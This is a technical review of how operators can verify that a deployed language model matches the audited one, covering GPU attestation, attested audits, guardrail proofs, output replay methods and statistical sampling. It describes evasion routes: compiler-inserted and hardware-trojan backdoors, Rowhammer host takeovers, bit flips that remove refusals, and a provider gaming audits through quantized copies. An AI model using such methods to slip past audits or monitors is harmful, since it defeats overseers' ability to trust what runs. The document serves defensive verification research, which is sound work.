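*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how attestation works on the H100, which belongs to NVIDIA's first generation of GPUs with a confidential mode. NVIDIA documents few of the details, so the researchers intercepted messages between the driver and the chip to work them out.

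The factory burns a secret key into fuses on each H100. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs attestation reports. A chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA, and the verifier checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's expected values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails attestation.

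The components that Gu and colleagues list do not include the weights. The check comes before the user switches the GPU to its ready state, so there is normally no model to measure yet. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and has NVIDIA-approved firmware, whatever model it runs later.

Software has to measure the weights. Imamura sketches a design in which an open-source server runs inside a protected virtual machine. The processor measures the server, the server hashes the weights as it loads them, and the signed report includes that hash. Verifiers can trust the hash because they can read the code that calculated it. Imamura's prototype audits Python code, not a language model, so this part is still only a design.

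The verifier needs evidence about both the virtual machine and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that combines an Intel report on the virtual machine with an NVIDIA report on the GPU. In *EnclaveX* (2026), adding a report on the application itself increased attestation time by about 1%, but the test used a minimal application, so this figure excludes the seconds needed to hash a large model.

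The server hashes the weights in main memory and then sends them to the GPU over a connection that the machine's owner could tamper with. The hardware encrypts this data and checks its integrity on arrival, so swapping in other weights along the way should fail. But Gu and colleagues found a weakness in the control messages sent over the same connection. The messages' contents are encrypted but some accompanying data is not, and an attacker could use this to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting that data as well.

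### Attaching a safety score to a hash

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for three parties who don't trust one another. The model's provider wants to keep the weights secret. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret, so that the provider can't train the model to pass them. Users want to know that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

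The protocol has an optional preparation stage for models too large for the protected environment. The environment starts from a public software image, creates a new pair of encryption keys and publishes a report that covers the image and the public key. After checking the report, the provider encrypts the model with the public key and sends it to the environment. The environment quantizes the model, hashes the full and quantized versions, and publishes a signed statement that the quantized version came from the full one.

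For the audit, a new environment starts in the same way. The provider sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test program and questions. The environment runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that prevents the model or the test program from interfering with the measurements. It then publishes the score and a signed statement in a public log. According to the paper's text, this statement links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. In the pseudocode, however, the environment signs only the hashes and publishes the score beside them. Anyone building the system should sign the score too, or somebody could replace it.

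When a user later prompts the model, another environment downloads the audit statements and loads the provider's weights. It hashes the weights and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the statements. Otherwise it answers the prompt and signs a report containing the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. The user checks this report against the public log. If the reply is harmful, the user can show the report to a regulator as evidence of a shortcoming in the audit.

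### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's protected environments. Nitro relies on Amazon's hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers, so users of the prototype must trust Amazon. The enclaves ran only on ordinary processors and had limited memory, so the researchers used a 4-bit copy of the model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations, and repeated the tests without an enclave and on a GPU.

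| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge questions correct | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that the enclave run cost 2.2 times as much as a run on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as one on a GPU. But the paper's table shows that the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run, and that 21.7 matches the ratio between the four-core run without an enclave and the GPU run.

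Most of that difference comes from the lack of a GPU. When both setups used four cores, the enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, and the price doubled because enclaves require renting a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

Even the prototype is fast enough for an occasional audit. The toxicity test allows up to 256 tokens per reply, so generating 500 replies takes at most about 19 hours and costs around $7. But the protocol's last stage needs every conversation to run in a protected environment, and few people would want to use a chatbot that generates fewer than two tokens a second.

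### Whether a quantized copy's score applies to the full model

The preparation stage lets a provider audit a quantized copy and serve the full model. Schnabl and colleagues present the copy's audit as a valid approximation. The signed statement proves that the copy's weights were derived from the full model's, but it doesn't prove that the two models behave alike.

In their toxicity tests, the 4-bit copy gave toxic replies to 2.4% of prompts and the 16-bit model to 2.6%, a difference of one reply in 500. A separate comparison of 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies found 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies. But the same 4-bit copy scored anywhere from 1.7% to 2.4% depending on the set-up, so random variation could easily hide a small effect. With rates this low, 500 prompts can't rule out a difference of nearly two percentage points, which would almost double the number of toxic replies. Only 1.78% of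 the test prompts, or about nine in 500, were jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

In Zahran and colleagues' tests of intact models, all three models answered more harmful requests in INT4 than in FP16, by 1.9 to 3.2 percentage points. This hints at a small loss of safety, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 159 requests, so each gap is only three to five replies.

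The risk is greater if someone has tampered with the full model, because converting it to INT4 can hide part of the damage. An auditor who tested the INT4 copy of Zahran and colleagues' altered Llama-3.2-3B would have found less than half the full model's rate of harmful answers.

A dishonest provider might deliberately produce a model that behaves badly even though its 4-bit copy passes the audit. Quantization rounds many different weights to the same value. With steps of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore share the same 4-bit copy, and the provider could search among them for one that behaves badly. The Attestable Audits experiments don't test for this.

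The safest policy is to audit the exact copy that users will get. This was difficult in 2025 because confidential computing hardware did not yet support models that need several GPUs. The Blackwell benchmarking paper describes systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs, so there is now less reason to audit a smaller substitute.

### Attesting the guardrail instead of the model

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply attestation to a guardrail, a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs. They address the problem of developers who advertise a guardrail but don't run it.

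Their system puts the guardrail in a small public program inside a Nitro enclave. The enclave measures this program at start-up, and the developer then loads a private agent into it. All messages to and from the agent pass through the program. For each reply, the enclave signs a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the prompt and reply.

The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials with a modified guardrail, all 100 with a modified report and all 100 with a modified reply. The enclave made guardrail checks and replies 25% to 38% slower, and signing added a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, but that was only 19 cents.

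Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the result as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. The guardrail's code is also public, so a malicious developer can practise against it until harmful replies get through. The enclave doesn't measure the agent, which might exploit a flaw in the surrounding program to bypass the guardrail.

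The proof also does not cover the hardware that runs the models. In the experiment, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on other companies' servers, and the enclave only exchanged messages with them. A flipped bit in either model would not affect the proof. However, a working guardrail could still block some harmful replies from a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests, a protection missing from Attestable Audits, which does not screen replies.

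### Whether an attested model is as safe as the tested one

A model that did well in its safety tests can give less safe replies on a server than the tests suggest, even when a valid attestation report proves that the server loaded the same model.

Suppose a server loads a model at nine o'clock and stores the hash of its weights. At ten, a bit in one weight flips. At eleven, a user sends a new random number and receives a report with a valid signature and the correct hash. The random number proves that the chip signed the report at eleven, but the hash is of the weights as they were at nine, so the report doesn't show the flipped bit.

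Duddu and He's design has this gap, since it hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result for every later reply. Schnabl and colleagues start a new enclave for each user's session and check the weights again, so a damaged weight can last only until the session ends. This delays the start of each session by up to two minutes while the model loads.

The checks that the industry calls runtime attestation may miss faults in a running model. Imamura describes a widely used Linux system that records the hash of each file the machine opens. It would detect an altered weights file but not a bit flipped in memory, which leaves the file unchanged. Periodically hashing the weights in memory would detect the flip, and HammerWatch, a prototype by Herrmann and colleagues, can attest to signs of memory disturbance as they occur. Neither method detects a processor that multiplies wrongly.

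The damage from a bit flip depends on whether the memory is encrypted. Processors encrypt a protected machine's main memory with AES, a cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. If one encrypted bit flips and error correction doesn't repair it, decryption scrambles the whole block, not just one weight. This makes accidental damage worse but prevents an attacker from choosing the new values. Gu and colleagues note that GPUs have to hold the data they are working on unencrypted. Isolation stops other software from reading or writing that memory, but a flip there still changes exactly one bit, as the attacks on refusals require.

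A report is also worthless if someone other than the chip can sign it. Published physical attacks have extracted signing keys from current trusted execution environments, so a valid report proves little when someone with a reason to cheat has physical access to the machine. Imamura therefore recommends running audits on the hardware of a neutral third party, such as a cloud company. When a manufacturer finds a vulnerability and revokes the affected platform version, audit certificates from that version become invalid, and someone has to rerun the audits.

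Even with sound hardware, the score is only an estimate. Twelve toxic replies out of 500 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.2% to 4.2% on similar prompts, and are weak evidence about different prompts. The developer may also have run several audits and published only the best. Imamura suggests that verifiers specify which tests they require instead of accepting whatever the developer presents.

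Model replies are usually partly random, so running the same prompt again may not reproduce a signed reply. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that the signature ties a reply to a machine in a known state, but does not show that it is the only reply the model could have given. More generally, Bicakci (2026) writes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

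Attestation can still detect some of the failures that matter most for safety, such as a server loading the wrong model or a file that was altered before loading. Matching hashes also let safety results from one machine count as evidence about thousands of others, if other checks cover what happens after loading.

### What providers offer

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates how ready such methods are, based on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026. Google and Amazon rent out protected environments, but according to the survey neither includes them in its main language model service. The survey finds no documentation from Anthropic or OpenAI of confidential inference (running a model inside a protected environment). Ansari estimates that attested inference is two to three years from deployment and attributes the delay to companies' product decisions,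 since the technology already exists.

The survey may understate what is available. It leaves out Microsoft's Azure on the grounds that Azure's OpenAI service largely duplicates OpenAI's own. But Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. Bicakci also cites work by Anthropic on confidential inference, as do Jin and colleagues, who date it to June 2025. Anthropic may not offer this published design as a service, so Ansari may still be right about its products.

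Ansari found no provider that issues a signed certificate linking a reply to its prompt, the model's weights and the protected environment, and estimates that such certificates need another five to ten years of research. Amazon, Google and OpenAI have offered tools for evaluating models, but none signs the results. As of May 2026, customers of the four surveyed companies therefore could not use these services to check whether a reply came from an audited model.

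## When the chip, firmware or compiler is itself compromised

Every detector described so far relies on some component to count errors, calculate hashes or sign reports. An attacker who controls that component can make it report that nothing is wrong. The attacker usually can't tamper with all the evidence, and what they can tamper with depends on whether they control the host computer, the firmware or driver, the compiler, or the chip's circuits.

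### An intruder with full control of the host

The host is the computer that contains the GPU. Its operating system loads the model and keeps most of the error logs. An intruder with root access (unrestricted control of the operating system) can rewrite those logs, replace the weights and falsify any hash that the host's software calculates.

Three 2026 papers, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues), *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and *GeForge* (Wan), show how an ordinary GPU program can take over the host. All three attacks use Rowhammer to corrupt the tables that determine what memory a program can reach. The program can then read and change everything in the GPU's memory, and from there it reaches the host. An IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access, should prevent that last step.

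| Attack | Needs ECC off | Needs IOMMU off | Effect on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | yes | no | root access |
| GDDRHammer | yes | yes | reads and writes all memory |
| GeForge | yes | yes | reads and writes all memory, root access |

Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off by default in a machine's start-up settings, so the last two attacks don't need an unusual configuration. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on because NVIDIA's driver, the host software that controls the GPU, doesn't check some of the data that the GPU writes into memory they share. Lin and colleagues found dozens of these missing checks. They also took over the host from an L4, a data-centre card, using simulated bit flips.

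Turning on ECC stops all three attacks as published, although the later GPUThor attack took over a machine with ECC on. Lin and colleagues list GPUBreach's effectiveness against a GPU in confidential mode as "unknown".

An intruder with root access can't sign a report with a security chip's key unless someone has extracted that key. They also can't remove events from the chip's running fingerprint without a reboot, or change logs that the machine has already sent elsewhere. These records are most useful for showing that a break-in happened, but they don't show what the intruder did to the model afterwards.

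A hash of the weights may not reveal tampering with the software that runs the model. In one GPUBreach experiment, the researchers changed a single branch (a point where a program chooses between two paths) in the GPU's working copy of NVIDIA's matrix library. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, roughly what random guessing among 1,000 categories would give. The weights and the library file on disk were unchanged, and running time changed by less than 7%.

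Lin and colleagues call this attack stealthy, and it does evade integrity checks, but anyone who looked at the model's answers would notice it at once. A test like LM-Fix, which compares the model's internal values with an earlier record, should also detect it if the comparison runs on a machine the intruder doesn't control. The experiment doesn't show whether a change to the code could weaken a language model's refusals without affecting its other abilities. Accidental damage of this kind is probably rare, since none of 1,000 changes to randomly chosen branches ruined all the models.

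### Altered firmware and drivers

NVIDIA's GPUs contain a small management processor whose firmware starts the GPU and allocates its resources. Error counts, temperatures, clock speeds and the chip's own power readings pass through this firmware and then the driver, so an attacker who alters either one can forge them all.

Firmware can't forge a measurement that another component takes before the firmware starts. The H100 is designed so that the key that signs its reports depends partly on such a measurement. A card that starts with altered firmware should therefore have a different key that NVIDIA hasn't certified. But if an attacker exploits a flaw in genuine firmware after start-up, the card keeps the right key and its reports still pass.

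Thunderspy, a 2020 attack that Lin and colleagues discuss, exploited the lack of such a measurement in the controllers of Thunderbolt ports, which connect external devices to a computer. The controllers didn't verify their own firmware, so an attacker with physical access could replace it, bypass the port's security checks and take control of the host. Because the attack targeted a port rather than an AI chip, it is evidence of the general weakness but not that any particular GPU has it.

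### A compiler that changes the model

A compiler can change a model's behaviour even if nobody has tampered with it. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) demonstrates this with backdoors, hidden rules that change a model's output when a particular trigger appears in the input. The researchers built models in which the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with them. After an official, unmodified compiler translated the models, the trigger worked every time. On inputs without the trigger, each compiled model made the same predictions as the original.

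This attack requires no forged evidence. The hash of the weights is correct, the compiler is the official version, and a signed report could truthfully confirm both. The running model would still behave differently from the tested one, because the tests ran on the model before compilation. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing the compiled program that users will get and publishing its hash. They would still miss the backdoor if their tests didn't include the trigger, and comparing replies to ordinary prompts before and after compilation wouldn't reveal it.

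A tampered compiler can falsify its own logs and test results, but it is easier to expose in one respect because it can't change what a clean copy produces on another computer. If the compiler always gives identical output for the same source, the operator can compile the model on both computers and compare the files.

*FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem with a tool that turns a neural network into a circuit design. The researchers inserted malicious logic while the tool was generating the circuit, without altering the model or its weights. None of the checks in the design process detected the change. On a circuit board, the logic reduced accuracy as intended, while speed stayed close to normal. A counter activated the logic, so a short safety test could finish before the fault appeared.

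### A circuit altered in design or manufacture

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. According to *CITADEL* (2026), it usually has a trigger that activates under a rare condition and a payload that does the damage. Attackers can insert one at any stage from the first design files to fabrication. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) notes that trojans may go undetected in functional tests and be expensive or impossible to remove from a finished chip. Reloading clean weights, which fixes most bit flips, would not remove a trojan.

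Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, studied this threat in networks that recognise handwritten digits. They could make a chosen input produce a chosen answer by altering the hardware for an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer. Ordinary test data did not reveal the change. *Evil from Within* (2023) put a trojan into a commercial accelerator from the chip company Xilinx. The model's files stayed the same, so defences that inspect the model could not detect the trojan.

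*HAMLOCK* (2025) divides the attack between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts the weights so that at most three neurons respond unusually strongly to a trigger, which does no harm on an ordinary chip. On the altered chip, a circuit detects this response and forces a wrong answer. An auditor could test these weights on an unaltered chip and find nothing wrong. A server with the altered chip could then truthfully report the hash of the audited weights.

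A chip with a trojan can forge any count, hash or status report it produces. It may also get a valid signature for false data if the altered circuit can feed that data to the part of the chip that signs. It can't change the results of a separate chip. Safety tests on the suspect chip are evidence of how it behaves while the trojan is inactive, but they show little about how it behaves once the trojan is triggered.

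*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that trojans in GPUs or TPUs could corrupt models or add backdoors. The demonstrations described here used only image classifiers and small or programmable accelerators, and adding logic to a programmable chip is far easier than altering a data-centre GPU at the factory. *Evil from Within* acknowledges that its attack requires a very capable adversary, but considers it within reach of well-organised groups. A trojan that targets refusals is at least plausible, since Kazemi and colleagues found single neurons that control whether a language model refuses, and HAMLOCK needs to monitor at most three neurons.

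### Side channels as leaks

A computation's running time, power draw and electromagnetic emissions depend partly on its operations and data. Security researchers call these unintended signals side channels and have mostly studied them as a way to steal information.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of threats to AI systems, lists attacks that use timing to steal neural networks and others that work out their structure from electromagnetic emissions. One uses emissions to steal weights from NVIDIA GPUs. *What's Your NIC Whispering?* (2026) cites attacks that learn a neural network's structure from a GPU's magnetic field or a device's power use. Its own method recognises hostile activity from a network card's emissions, which is closer to what an operator would want to do with a GPU.

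If a thief can learn about a model from these signals, an operator can in principle use them to check which model is running. The operator records a profile of a machine known to be clean and compares later measurements with it. An intruder can rewrite a log on the machine but can't easily falsify readings from a separate sensor attached to its power supply. The chip's own power readings don't offer this protection, because they pass through its firmware.

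### Checking a model by its power use

*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) tested whether a chip's power use can reveal tampering with the neural network it runs. Paul and Zuzak ran four small networks on a microcontroller, a small processor of the kind found in sensors and medical devices, and measured its power use through the voltage across a resistor. They altered the networks by inserting backdoors, retraining on bad data, or injecting faults. In 1,600 test cases, Michscan detected every alteration using power data from five runs, and the researchers observed no false alarms.

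In a single run on the same input, a clean image-recognition model and a retrained one produced power traces that looked alike, and a standard measure of similarity barely separated them. Averaging 150 traces made the difference clear. If the noise in each trace is independent, averaging that many reduces it by a factor of about 12, the square root of 150.

Michscan can work with only five runs because it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups of measurements. Suppose an operator has 24 similarity scores from clean runs and five new scores that are all lower than the clean ones. If the model hasn't changed, each of the 118,755 possible sets of five from the 29 scores is equally likely to be the lowest five, so chance would produce this result about once in 119,000 checks.

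That probability is correct only if the measurements are independent. A warmer room could change all five new runs together and cause a false alarm. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that temperature and other activity on the chip affect the traces. Their experiment produced no false alarms, but even if all 1,600 cases had used clean models, that would only suggest a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%.

### Whether a few changed bits would be visible

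The attacks that remove a language model's refusals change a few bits in its weights. The GPU still performs the same operations in the same order, so the time per token should hardly change. On some devices, timing may depend slightly on the numbers being processed, since *SoK* lists an attack based on the timing of floating-point multiplication. But timing is much better suited to detecting a different number of layers than one altered weight.

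Power and emissions are more promising because they also depend on the data. On a microcontroller, which handles only a few numbers at a time, a changed weight changes the trace at a recognisable moment. But a GPU performs thousands of operations at once, so the effect of one weight is a tiny part of the total signal.

Averaging can recover a small signal if the operator repeats the same input often enough. If each trace has random noise of size *σ* and the change shifts the signal by *d*, the average of *N* traces has noise *σ*/√*N*. For the shift to be three times as large as the noise, the operator needs

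*N* = (3*σ*/*d*)²

traces. Suppose, as an invented example, that the shift is one-thousandth of the noise. The operator then needs nine million traces, which would take about two days at 50 runs a second. Users' requests couldn't serve as test inputs because their contents differ, and those differences would swamp the effect of the changed weight.

This calculation is too pessimistic for some flips. A flip in a top exponent bit can change the values in every later layer and so affect many operations. A flip that barely changes those values would be almost undetectable, but it would usually be harmless too. The difficult case is a change that greatly alters the model's computation on harmful requests but barely alters it on the operator's test input. Including harmful requests in the test would probably help, because the altered computation would then run while the sensor was recording.

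Michscan doesn't show whether power measurements would detect faults or tampering on GPUs. Retraining and the usual ways of adding a backdoor change many weights, so they are easier to detect than a few flipped bits. The injected faults are closer to that case, but the tests used small networks on a microcontroller that ran nothing else. Power measurements are therefore worth testing on language models, but an operator couldn't yet rely on them to detect when a model stops refusing harmful requests.

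Another reason hardware trojans are difficult to detect with this method is that, according to *CITADEL*, their designers often try to minimise any effect on power, chip area and performance. An operator also needs a clean chip to record the profile. If the factory altered the whole batch, the profile will include the trojan's effects and later measurements will match it. *What's Your NIC Whispering?* cites a 2017 method that analyses emissions statistically to find trojans without a clean chip for comparison.

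Measurements detailed enough to reveal a changed weight might also help someone steal the weights. A provider could keep the measurements private, but customers would then have to trust the provider's report about them. Paul and Zuzak note that cloud customers can't currently use Michscan because they have no access to detailed power data. If a provider installed sensors, customers would also have to trust those sensors.

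### Reducing what has to be trusted

A sensor that checks a chip can itself be compromised, and so can a security chip that checks an operating system or a second computer that checks a compiler. Adding another checker never removes the need for trust, so a practical design tries to keep the trusted part small and use parts that one attacker is unlikely to control together.

Buying chips from separate vendors is the most direct protection against a trojan in one company's product. The operator can repeat some requests on the second vendor's chip and investigate any reply that differs by more than normal rounding would explain. This helps only if at least one of the repeated requests activates the trojan. If, for example, each vendor independently has a 1% chance of having shipped an altered chip, the chance that both did is 0.01%. If both also depend on one supplier, such as a factory or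 a maker of design software, that has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both chips are altered rises to about 0.11%.

Open designs let outsiders look for malicious or careless features before the chip is made. The GPUBreach researchers found the driver's unsafe assumptions by reading its code, although they also used the public code to develop their attack. Openness helps less against later changes. FINN-Tro added its logic while the circuit was being generated automatically, so reviewers would have had to inspect the generated design as well as the original model. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

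Inspectors can check a factory's work by physically comparing a finished chip with its design. For a large modern chip, this is slow and usually destructive, so they can examine only a sample. One thorough inspection may be enough if the factory has altered every chip, but if it has altered 1% of them, inspecting 50 chosen at random gives only about a 39% chance of finding an altered one. An attacker who modifies a few machines for one customer would probably go undetected.

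Using chips from separate vendors seems the best protection for an operator who has to use existing GPUs, because GPU designs are mostly secret and thorough inspection is impractical. Open designs and physical inspection suit the device that does the checking. Comparing two replies or reading a power sensor takes little computing power, so this device can use a simple, older chip that inspectors can examine in full.

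## Detecting the change from the model's outputs

A fault or an altered weight can harm users only by changing what the model writes, so an operator can also look for changes in its outputs. The operator can replay real requests on a trusted machine, repeat the safety tests on the live system, or send short fixed prompts whose outputs are sensitive to small changes in the model. Only the safety tests measure refusals or resistance to planted instructions. Replays and fixed prompts show that something has changed, as a hash does, but they also cover the arithmetic, the compiled code and the software that picks each token.

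### Why healthy machines disagree

Running a request twice and comparing the replies is an unreliable test for faults or tampering, because healthy machines often give different replies too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different replies, even though it always took the most probable token.

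The differences start with rounding, which varies with the order of additions. That order depends on the batch size, the kernel (the compiled routine for an operation), the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share the model. In mixture-of-experts models, other people's requests in the same batch can also affect which weights process a token.

These effects are tiny and usually don't change which token the model chooses. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different text, and the replies diverge. Comparing whole replies would therefore raise false alarms on many healthy machines.

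### Replaying a reply on a trusted machine

To avoid this drift, the verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply into the reference model together. At each position, it works out which token the reference model would have picked after the same preceding text, so an early difference doesn't invalidate later comparisons. This is also faster than generating the reply, because the GPU can process all the tokens at once.

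Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, also removes the intended randomness. Their sampling software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed that generated the random numbers can add the same ones. Suppose the reference model's totals are 7.31 for one token and 7.30 for another. If the server picked the second, rounding is a likely explanation for the gap of 0.01, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of 3.21 that would result from picking a token with a total of 4.10.

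The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens. To set the tolerance, it collects averages from machines known to be correct and chooses a threshold that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed. On correctly configured machines, more than 98% of tokens matched the reference exactly. With minor misconfigurations, the figure was often still above 95%, so a single reply is seldom enough to show whether a machine is misconfigured.

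The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from a misconfigured server scores worse than a batch from a correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Tokens checked | Weights cut to 4 bits | Key-value cache cut to 8 bits | Sampling randomness (temperature) raised by 10% |
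|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The change in temperature was hard to detect because the researchers accepted several hardware set-ups as correct, which widened the tolerance. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

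Setting the tolerance also requires deciding what counts as the same model. One widely used software library made this Qwen model diverge from the reference at least as much as compressing its cache to 8 bits did. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of their main set of correct machines and note that users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable. Nobody measured whether the library changed the model's refusals.

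A server can also send internal values with its reply, and these values carry more information than the tokens. A second method from the same paper, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the values and rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent, or if the mantissas differ too much.

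TOPLOC made no errors in its tests. Across different GPUs and software, correct runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67 and runs with a different model at least 125. Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at error statistics from these experiments, which partly explains the perfect score, but the gap between 28 and 67 is reassuring. The margin was much smaller between 16-bit and 8-bit inference, and they expect slight fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to be harder to detect.

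Methods like TOPLOC also can't check how the server picked its tokens. They show that the reference model would produce matching internal values when processing the text, but not that it would have generated that text. A server could therefore pass the check even if its sampling software picked poor tokens.

### Narrowing the tolerance

Any check that tolerates some difference can miss a small change. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines a related check, in which a verifier rebuilds a quantized model file and compares the weights. Ordinary differences between build environments were large enough to hide small changes to about 0.2% of the weights, which is 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. Large changes to a few weights, such as flips in a top exponent bit, are easier to find if the verifier looks at the largest difference as well as the average.

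Comparing shorter stretches of the computation helps, because rounding errors accumulate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that the error grew with the number of layers recomputed in one stretch. A verifier can shorten each stretch by restarting from recorded values more often, but the server then has to hash and store more of them.

Another approach is to eliminate the numerical differences between correct kernels. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) studies INT8 models whose scale factors are all powers of two. Integer sums come out the same in any order, and multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent, so no rounding occurs. Correct kernels therefore produce identical bits, except in special cases such as overflow, and any other difference is a fault. Operators would have to convert their models to this format and repeat the safety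 tests on the converted versions.

Outsiders can't replay requests to a model whose weights are secret. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider commit cryptographically to a full-precision model and then prove, for selected requests, how far the served model's probabilities were from the full-precision model's. The check permits a limited distance between the two. Proving a complete calculation has so far been very slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one earlier system would need about 23 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model.

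### How many replies to check

Replaying everything would be expensive, so verifiers replay a random sample. If a fraction *f* of replies deviate, the chance that *n* checked replies include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of replies deviate, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one that does. For other small fractions *f*, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/*f* replies, which is 3,000 if one in 1,000 deviates and three million if one in a million does.

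The rule holds only if a replay always exposes a deviating reply. If it exposes only one in five, 1,500 checks are needed instead of 300. False alarms matter just as much. If each check has a 1% chance of flagging a correct reply, a healthy machine also has a 95% chance of at least one alarm in 300 checks. A single alarm is therefore a reason to check more replies from the same machine, preferably with a stricter test.

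Sampling also discourages cheating. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC on computers its organisers didn't control. Contributors lost rewards for invalid batches and didn't know which batches the organisers would check, so they had reason to do all the work honestly. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a record can contain invalid computation outside the part that was checked, so the sample has to cover whole replies as well as whole machines.

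Random sampling is unlikely to catch changes that affect only rare inputs. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one request out of ten million, the verifier needs about 30 million random checks for a 95% chance of including a triggered request. A selective loss of refusals could also be hard to detect. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, and only the replies to those requests deviated beyond the tolerance, the verifier would need about 30,000 checks for the same chance. The operator can improve the odds in this case by replaying every request that a content filter flags. That doesn't help with a secret trigger, because the operator doesn't know which requests to select.

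Altered weights may also shift the model's output probabilities on ordinary requests enough for a replay to detect. The published tests, by Karvonen and colleagues and by Ong and colleagues, used changes such as quantization, which affects most of the weights. Neither group tested the attacks on refusals, which flip 25 bits or fewer. Some of those flips make a weight thousands of times larger, so a replay might well detect them.

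### Repeating the safety tests

Safety tests measure the quantity that matters, but they need many runs to separate a real change from chance. Let *p*₁ be the rate on the reference machine and *p*₂ the rate on the suspect one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, each machine needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

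independent runs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Rubey and colleagues replayed a fault that raised attack success from 31% to 43%. For a change of this size, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.214 + 0.245) / 0.0144, or about 250 runs on each machine. Even with that many runs, the test would miss one in five such changes.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the difference is squared in the denominator. Testing many machines also increases the number of runs each one needs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 out of 1,000 healthy machines would fail each round. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole fleet near 5%, the operator can divide the 5% by the number of tests, which replaces the 1.96 with a larger number.

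| Rise in attack success | Runs per machine, one comparison | 1,000 machines tested once | 1,000 machines tested daily for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% to 43% | 250 | 760 | 1,200 |
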